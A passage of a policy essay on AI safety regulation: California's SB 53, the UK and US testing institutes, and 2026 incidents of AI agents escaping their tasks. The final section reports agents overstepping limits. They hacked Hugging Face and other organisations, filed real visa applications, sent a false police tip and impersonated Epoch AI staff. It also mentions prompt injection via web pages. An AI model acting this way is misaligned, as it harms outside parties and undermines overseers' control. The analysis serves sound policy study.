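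This is a serious fault in a law meant mainly to collect evidence, because companies can choose whether to report most small failures. The public learned about the 2026 escapes because companies disclosed them. The companies may also have filed confidential reports, since the law encourages some voluntary reporting, but outsiders will not know how many incidents were reviewed until the first annual summary.

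The state's strongest response so far also relied on laws other than SB 53. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both general laws much older than the AI statute (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims. The lawsuit supports Mittelsteadt's view that existing law can be applied to harmful conduct involving AI, though only after the harm and with penalties of $2,500 per violation.

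The first year went better politically for supporters of small steps. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). In August 2026 it called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked California to strengthen it (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. It also asked for better protection against models that bypass internal security.

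SB 53 may have contributed to this change by showing that companies could operate under a frontier law. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing incident and could expect new rules anyway. Its proposal closely fits the Hugging Face attack and contains little about other dangers, such as biological weapons. OpenAI also described state laws as a possible basis for a national standard, which would save it from having to follow several different state laws.

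Carnegie researchers Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a long guide to SB 53, two months before the law's first annual reports were due. They describe an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's, and they think SB 53 eases it by producing evidence for later laws. But they find that California still needs more capacity for testing and assessing models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. They also expect early choices, such as how much detail a framework should have and how officials sort incident reports, to shape the state's risk management for years.

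The last prediction is plausible, so the quality of the first officials matters. Michael Chen, one of the guide's writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which gives the state at least one person who has studied the law closely. But the companies that officials are supposed to check are recruiting from the same small group of experts. Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert report and also worked on the guide, now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the guide, has gone to OpenAI.

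### California's return to the 2024 proposals

Newsom signed two more AI safety laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to use an auditor. California is therefore developing an auditing profession before making audits compulsory, as people who favour building capacity before imposing binding rules would advise. If legislators later require audits, they will already have a list of qualified auditors.

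That month he also ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the safety laws by 16 November. He told Politico that California needed "to continue to iterate", in an interview republished in California Political Review's *Newsom floats prospect of special session or executive action on AI* (2026). The recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names four outside experts who advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

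| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already killed or injured someone | A wider range of events |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None required | Required, with auditors licensed by the state |
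| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No duty | Developers must demonstrate that they can, and the state may order it in an emergency |
| Safety standards | Company protocol, with a legal duty of reasonable care | Company framework | Baseline set by the state |

The new proposals go beyond SB 1047 in some ways. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could limit how AI is used to design AI, and developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. A surcharge on auditors' fees would pay for CalCompute.

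A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. In their report, the advisers therefore suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. This would make auditors more independent, but officials would need to know which organisation was competent to test for each danger.

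Supporters of strict rules can point out that California lost two years before returning to much of SB 1047, the 2024 bill. Wiener made this point when he welcomed Newsom's order. If Newsom had signed the bill, its duties on incidents, shutdown and audits would have been in place before July 2026. Nobody knows whether they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A shutdown mechanism helps only if someone notices in time that the agents have escaped, and annual audits could easily have missed the fault.

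Newsom's defenders can reply that in 2024 loss of control was mostly a theoretical concern and there was no licensed profession of AI auditors. Now that there are documented incidents and some industry agreement, a strict law may pass more easily and fit the danger better. SB 53 also helps their case because the state can amend it, building on an office and a legal vocabulary it already has. Several recommendations only replace a number or widen a definition in the statute. Their case is weaker, though, because little of the evidence came from SB 53 itself, at least in public.

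Speed is also a problem. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom's administration drafted a bill and wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days. The bill would let the state order a shutdown if an AI system posed an imminent danger and its developer was unable or unwilling to contain it. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that Newsom thought a normal session would take five or six months longer. But a two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and all its unfinished bills lapsed. Legislative expert Chris Micheli said on 2 December that a special session was unlikely and that the work would probably pass to the new legislature in January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026).

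Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor on 4 January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. But California could not change the law in the year of the attack, even though it had experts, a draft and a sympathetic governor within months. An early step saves drafting time, but legislators must still vote to tighten the rules unless they have already given an agency the power to do so.

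### The compute threshold as a test of lock-in

The figure of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, comes from the reporting requirements in the 2023 US executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order, but SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure. The EU chose 10^25, a tenth as much. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore counts as potentially risky under EU law, but its developer has no duties under SB 53.

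Newsom signed SB 53 even though it uses the same threshold he had criticised in SB 1047. The two decisions may be consistent, because a misplaced threshold does less damage when it triggers a published report than when it triggers an audit or a release ban. But his worry about false security still applies, because SB 53, like SB 1047, does not cover small models with dangerous abilities.

Training compute has probably become a worse guide to risk since 2023, partly because of the improvement in algorithms that Reuel and Undheim had in mind. Suppose, for example, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. Training a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, well below California's threshold, and would fall below the European threshold a year later. Developers can also use a large model's output to train a small one. And a model may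 solve harder problems if it spends longer on each answer or if hundreds of copies work together, as they did against Hugging Face.

SB 53 counts the computation used in a model's original training and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trying tasks and receiving feedback. It does not count the computation a finished model uses when it runs.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable for fixed thresholds to work well. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an official can check it without testing the model. They would use compute to decide which models to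 examine more closely, and base any strict duties on the results. This is a good defence of the EU's rule, under which a company above the threshold can argue that its model is not especially risky and the Commission can add a model below it. SB 53 has no such second stage, so its compute threshold settles which models it covers.

The procedures for changing the number differ considerably:

- Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set a new figure by regulation from 2027, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models. The separate cost limit of $100 million would have stayed in the statute.
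- Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general revise the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In the final law, the Department of Technology makes recommendations and the legislature decides.
- In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

California chose the slowest of these options for its law. The instructions to the Department of Technology also favour keeping compute as the measure. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. These criteria are sensible, but compute meets them much better than a test of dangerous abilities does, because nobody can run such a test before the model exists. The department could fairly easily recommend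 a different compute threshold, but a move to another kind of measure would be harder to justify.

Pierson's coordination effects are visible here too, because part of the appeal of 10^26 was that others already used it. But it is too early to call this lock-in, since the number may have survived because it was convenient and no one had a better one. California has not yet received the first recommendation on whether to keep it. CalMatters' account of the November proposals mentions no change to the threshold, although their authors reconsidered many other parts of SB 53. The department's first report, due by January 2027, will be a much better test. If the report explains why the threshold misses dangerous models and legislators keep it anyway, that will be strong evidence of lock-in.

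### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

A safety framework has the opposite problem, because the company that must obey it can also change it. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, tests its models and uses outside assessors, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A large developer must follow its own framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

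Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published voluntarily in 2023, was an early model for such documents. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model's abilities exceeded the safeguards in place, and to resume only once the safeguards were adequate. The promise was demanding because a pause would be very expensive and Anthropic itself would decide when one was due.

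Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and on reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

The revision can be defended as learning, because a developer that stops alone may only lose its position to a less careful rival, and detailed risk reports could help outsiders more than a promise that might never apply. But the change also removed the commitment that would have hurt Anthropic most, at a time when competition was making it harder to keep. Outsiders can't tell from the policy which motive drove the change, and both may have. The EU's Omnibus raised a similar difficulty.

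SB 53 would allow a company to make the same change to a framework that the law covers, as long as it published and justified the change. This is better than a purely voluntary system because a company cannot quietly abandon its promises. But the law may also discourage companies from making specific promises, because a company risks a fine if it breaks a commitment to pause and very little if it promises only to "consider" pausing. No court has yet decided how vague a framework can be.

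Common rules could reduce the competitive pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, seven months after his company had given up most of its promise to stop unilaterally. These positions are compatible if companies don't pause mainly because they fear losing to rivals. Under the November recommendations, California would set baseline safety standards that every AI company's framework would have to meet. Companies could still revise their own commitments above that level, but the state would have to decide publicly to loosen the baseline.

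To write such a baseline, officials have to know which tests reveal a dangerous ability and which safeguards work. They can compare the frameworks and reports that companies publish under SB 53, but the companies write these themselves. California would need its own testers, or independent ones it could direct, to find out whether the practices it required were effective.

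## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have both tried to build the testing capacity that California lacks. Each government set up an AI safety institute in 2023 to examine advanced models, but gave it no power to make developers hand over a model, change it or stop its release. The institutes are therefore a good test of the idea that governments should hire experts before they legislate.

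### Testing by agreement

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people increasingly doubted that Britain could leave AI to its existing regulators. In 2023 ministers created the AI Safety Institute to monitor risks and hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, but they held back from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models.

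The American institute began under President Biden as a small division of the Commerce Department. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing, as described in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Under similar voluntary agreements, developers give the British institute access to unreleased models. Its scientists look for dangerous abilities and test the safeguards, and the developer can fix any problems they find before release. Ministers also learn what the models can do. Taking part gives developers expert testing that they can tell customers about, and they may also hope that cooperation will make a stricter law seem unnecessary.

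But companies can stop cooperating whenever these reasons no longer persuade them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that a company in a voluntary system can withhold a new model until after its release, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing if the institute disputes its view that a model is safe.

Developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to submit new models to the institute. By May 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried by press reports that the institute could not get some of them before release. The MPs wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, according to their statement on Wired-Gov, a site that republishes official notices. This sanction would have been mild, but it would have shown the public which developers had refused.

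### What the British institute can do

The British institute has had far more money than its American counterpart. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI and reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The Commons committee attributes the institute's work to companies' cooperation and its access to talented staff, and wants the government to protect both.

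In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said that it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a team to study criminal uses of AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The narrower remit probably helps the institute prepare for severe risks, but it leaves other harms to regulators with less technical expertise.

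Tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 illustrate what the institute has learned to do. The model attempted a simulated attack on a computer network and completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be chance, and the scores measure the model rather than the institute's skill. But it takes considerable expertise to build such a simulation, run an AI agent against it safely and repeat the exercise with the next version. The results also give the institute a baseline for judging later models. In some of its tests, agents have taken actions that nobody had asked for.

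What these institutes learn is much closer to the knowledge a government would need for a severe AI risk than anything Chinese officials learn by checking a chatbot's answers about politics. Their work supports the claim that officials can build technical skill without binding rules.

The institute has also survived the change of governing party in 2024 and the arrival of a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in July 2026. The department that housed it has since been abolished, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In the budget of October 2026 the government gave the institute an additional £120 million, nearly twice its current annual funding. The money is for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same budget provided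 £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

There is some evidence that ministers listen to the institute. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the end of November about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham asked them to publish the letter and told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the institute will publish proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries.

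AI was largely a peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, happened at about the same time as the letter, and a commentator cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credits both with changing his mind. It is impossible to say what the letter would have achieved alone. Still, when Burnham suddenly needed advice, his government had a team of specialists, as supporters of building capacity early would hope.

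The institute has had less chance to practise other parts of a regulator's work. Its testers can report that a model completed an attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but someone still has to decide whether that makes the model too dangerous to sell. The Commons committee lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in the British framework. The institute has never had to set such a limit, defend it in court or impose it on a company that disagreed. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described its role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

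The British institute has little experience of answering to Parliament. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to the institute's director that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. A small team with urgent technical work may reasonably consider such meetings a distraction, but regular parliamentary scrutiny will matter a great deal if the institute ever gets legal powers over companies.

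### Losing access to Mythos 5.1

In the late summer of 2026, the British institute could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mondaq describes this as Anthropic's decision and the first such case for a major model. It is unclear how freely Anthropic made that decision. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute wrote in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The article also mentions reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them.

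Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* makes the broader claim that the Trump administration had blocked access for testers abroad. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to models more widely. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list every model, so his announcement does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

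The reason for Anthropic's refusal matters to the design of a British law. A legal duty to share might have changed the company's mind if it simply preferred not to, but if it was following a request from its own government, a British duty would have conflicted with that request. Narayan acknowledged this weakness when he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

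The interruption seems to have been short, and the institute kept its staff and tests throughout. But if the institute can examine a model only after release, the people it is supposed to protect others from may already be using it, and testers lose the chance to have faults fixed before launch. The institute's capacity therefore depends partly on access to models before release, which a foreign company or government can suddenly withdraw.

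Britain also depends on AI companies for more than access. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new government laboratory for biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and its scientists may find the credits very useful. But the credits also give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models the institute tests.

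### Proposals for a British AI law

British governments have for years considered giving the institute a legal basis. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI. It agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation, promised to consult soon on binding rules for the most powerful models, and said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

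The planned bill would reportedly have made companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turned Britain's AI testing institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Both would have been small changes to an existing arrangement, which is how supporters of early steps expect voluntary work to develop into regulation.

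The bill did not appear. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is reasonable for AI in a bank or hospital, but those regulators do not see a frontier model before its release. In September 2026 Parliament's human rights committee was still asking for a new AI law and for the institute to have a statutory footing.

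Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. OpenAI has also called for AI-specific rules in Britain, with a central role for the institute. Some MPs want to go much further. A bill introduced by Alex Sobel would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, but it had no government support and was unlikely to progress, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

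The government has instead tried to use a cyber security bill already before Parliament. When Narayan described its plans on 12 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that they contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports her concern that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services harmed by AI, not to AI companies.

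A week later ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a model, for example, the model's developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim more narrowly, as finding out how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers planned to settle the details later through secondary legislation and consultation with industry, so the amendment's wording alone may not show how demanding the final rules will be.

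The amendment is an incremental step because ministers attached it to a law on another subject. This could save years, but it also leaves gaps, since a model could be dangerous for reasons unrelated to essential services or cyber security. The powers would also belong to the government in general, whereas a crossbench peer, Lord Tarassenko, proposed separate amendments to give the institute itself a statutory role. On 18 November the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to halt a release among the ten gaps.

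Smith's main objection is that burdensome rules may lead companies to release models late in Britain or not at all. She says Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on quick access to American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Delays are a serious concern because British engineers need the best models to find security flaws before attackers do. But Britain had no special law for frontier AI when these delays occurred, so something else must explain at least some of them. If the AI Act caused the whole gap between Britain and the EU, its effect would be four percentage points.

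Legal powers could also make cooperation less frank. Engineers who now discuss a worrying result informally might start to consult a lawyer first. It is too early to say whether the EU's cooperative supervision will survive the AI Office's new power to impose fines. Requiring companies only to provide access before a British release, and leaving testing otherwise unchanged, would limit this risk. But the requirement would have little force if a foreign government told a company to keep its model within the country.

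### The decline of the American centre

The United States is home to most of the leading developers, but its testing centre has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The US centre started as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

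The centre has lacked the stable leadership its work requires. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has been acting director since then. The centre has also lost other staff and stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

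In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

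Critics fear the centre could lose its independence. Political staff could soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed a large technology company, and outsiders would not know if the centre did not publish its findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security issue, which calls for secrecy and leaves less room for consumer protection and civil rights.

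Others see a chance for the centre to gain influence. A small office in the Commerce Department can easily go unnoticed, while people who work for the president's advisers may get more money and be heard before a decision is made. The British institute's recent experience gives this view some support. It is also part of the government, and its directors' letter mattered largely because the prime minister read it.

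The difference is that Burnham had the letter published, so MPs and journalists could judge his response. Closeness to political leaders is less worrying when outsiders can see the advice. CAISSI stopped publishing before the October plan, so the plan cannot have caused the halt. However, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in about April, and no public evidence shows whether they had any part in the halt. In November the centre had not resumed publication and had neither a permanent director nor a larger budget. The optimistic reading will look much more plausible if all three change.

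CAISSI's purpose has also become less clear. It has a role in the administration's voluntary system for testing models before release, which followed an executive order in June 2026. But in September the largest companies signed a one-page accord that relies on their own evaluations, outside audit firms and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The administration has not said how it will check compliance. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing plays if companies also arrange their own.

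### How testing capacity fades

The American centre's troubles show that political support can disappear while the need for testing grows. Even a well-supported institute loses capacity if it doesn't maintain its expertise and update its tests. When specialists leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they test, they take unwritten knowledge with them. Tests also become outdated. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives the example of an agent asked to book a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight, but an agent may do that and still make a huge mistake on the way, so testers now have to examine every step.

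The formula for the value of an early step can include this decline. In the earlier example, practice raised the chance of a competent response by 40 percentage points, and the step was worthwhile only if the gain was at least 12.5 points. Suppose an office that stops hiring and updating its tests loses 30 per cent of its remaining advantage each year. After three years about 13.7 points remain, which is just enough. After four years only 9.6 remain, and the government would have done better not to pay for the office, unless the office had reduced other harms in the meantime. The rate is invented, but at any similar rate a government would have to keep hiring and updating the tests for the office to be worthwhile in a crisis several years later.

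A statute could slow the decline by giving an institute a fixed mission, a budget line and a right of access, but it could not keep good staff from leaving or stop a president from appointing a poor director. Regular publication is an easier safeguard to adopt, since neither country needs a new law for it. If an institute publishes its methods and results, except for details that would help an attacker, other governments and researchers can continue the work after its staff leave.

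## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the reporting rules that followed

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic strayed several times from the tasks their developers had set and acted on real websites and computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. The known damage was limited, but the incidents showed that a developer could lose control of its agents and not notice for weeks, which could be far more serious with a more capable system. The incidents are therefore the best examples so far of the small failures that supporters of early regulation want governments to learn from.

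### How the incidents came to light

The best-known case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability had taken part in the attack.

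On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Anthropic made further disclosures in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

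In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that administers welfare and Medicare payments, and to three other systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data, according to a Guardian report cited in UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

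| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Services Australia | June | August | Mid-September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 8 October | 8 October |
| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October |

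The delays had different causes. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip and then told the police fairly quickly. OpenAI also took a long time to notice the Australian intrusion, but it then waited about another month before telling the government. A legal deadline could have shortened that second wait. It would have done little to get the Philadelphia police told sooner, because reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. Such a deadline may even discourage companies from looking hard for incidents. Earlier detection can also prevent further incidents. In the visa case, if Anthropic had noticed the single application in May, it might have prevented the 19 in August.

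Existing laws did little to make these incidents public. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the companies their agents had breached. The British testing institute, for instance, has seen agents take unrequested actions in its tests. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU law does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

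Voluntary reports can still be very good. In October the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist, and posed as its staff. Both organisations published accounts in November. Trajectory admitted that oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave, and Epoch proposed that testers get consent, monitor their agents throughout and report fully afterwards.

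Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, takes this as a sign that such reports will improve behaviour sooner than laws do. He compares them to the ship inspections that insurers paid for in the nineteenth century, long before governments regulated shipping. But he thinks each organisation was candid because it was certain the other would publish. A developer feels no such pressure if the victim never notices what the developer's agent did.

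### Washington's response

US officials had started preparing before the Hugging Face attack. The government's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing procedures for handling computer incidents. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problem for the standards agency NIST, which also planned a workshop to inform later guidelines. In June, Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The White House's main response came in the autumn.

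| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| 4 October | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | No stated power to enforce the accord |
| 9 October | The task force demands immediate disclosure of incidents | Officials call it an obligation but name no penalty |
| 15 October | The task force adopts its charter | Starts 120 days for recommendations |
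| 16 October | Three agencies publish incident practices | Voluntary |
| 3 December | Companies accept dates for auditors and board committees | Commitments under a voluntary accord |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the accord seems to have no legal force, and that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

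Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Its demand of 9 October followed Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force regarded reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. However, MeriTalk (2026) reports that on 17 October Clayton cited the visa case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the demand had not already created a legal duty. Most companies may still comply while the president is paying attention, because staying silent would risk angering the White House.

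The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that adopting the charter started the 120-day period, so it ends around 12 February 2027. Officials discussed no new laws or rules. They asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the control of models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a system for developers to report incidents.

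At the December meeting the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. iDNES.cz (2026) adds that the committees are to supervise the teams that run the controls.

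These dates are useful because outsiders can check in February whether each company has an auditor and a committee, though they will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said in October that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But the government may not be able to check much. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) reports that people who work in national security expressed this doubt in a survey. The federal testing centre also has little money and has lost staff.

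None of these steps gave developers a new legal duty. Developers still have to obey state reporting laws, EU law and older rules on cybersecurity incidents, and people their agents harm can still sue them.

### What counts as a control incident

The 16 October practices are the federal government's most substantial response so far. NIST wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the federal testing centre took part despite its troubles. The agencies also reused NIST's general cybersecurity framework and its guide to handling computer incidents, both much older than AI agents. This is fairly good evidence that capacity from one field can help with a new problem in another, although the framework came from ordinary cybersecurity and not from any early AI law.

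The agencies had to define what they wanted companies to report. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaches limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. According to National Law Review, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a normal cybersecurity incident. The Hugging Face attack was both kinds of incident. The police tip was only a control incident, because the model sent a message it should not have sent but did not break into anything.

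Under the federal definition, a control incident does not have to harm anyone outside the company. This makes the definition much broader than California's and much better for a government that wants to learn from small failures, but companies don't have to use it.

An action is not "uninstructed" if an outsider caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. The exclusion separates two problems with different remedies. A company can try to block hidden commands, but if an agent exceeds its task without them, the company has to look at how it trained and confined the agent. Counting only control incidents could still mislead officials, because an agent hijacked by a criminal can do just as much damage. Michael's reporting system is supposed to cover hijacked agents too.

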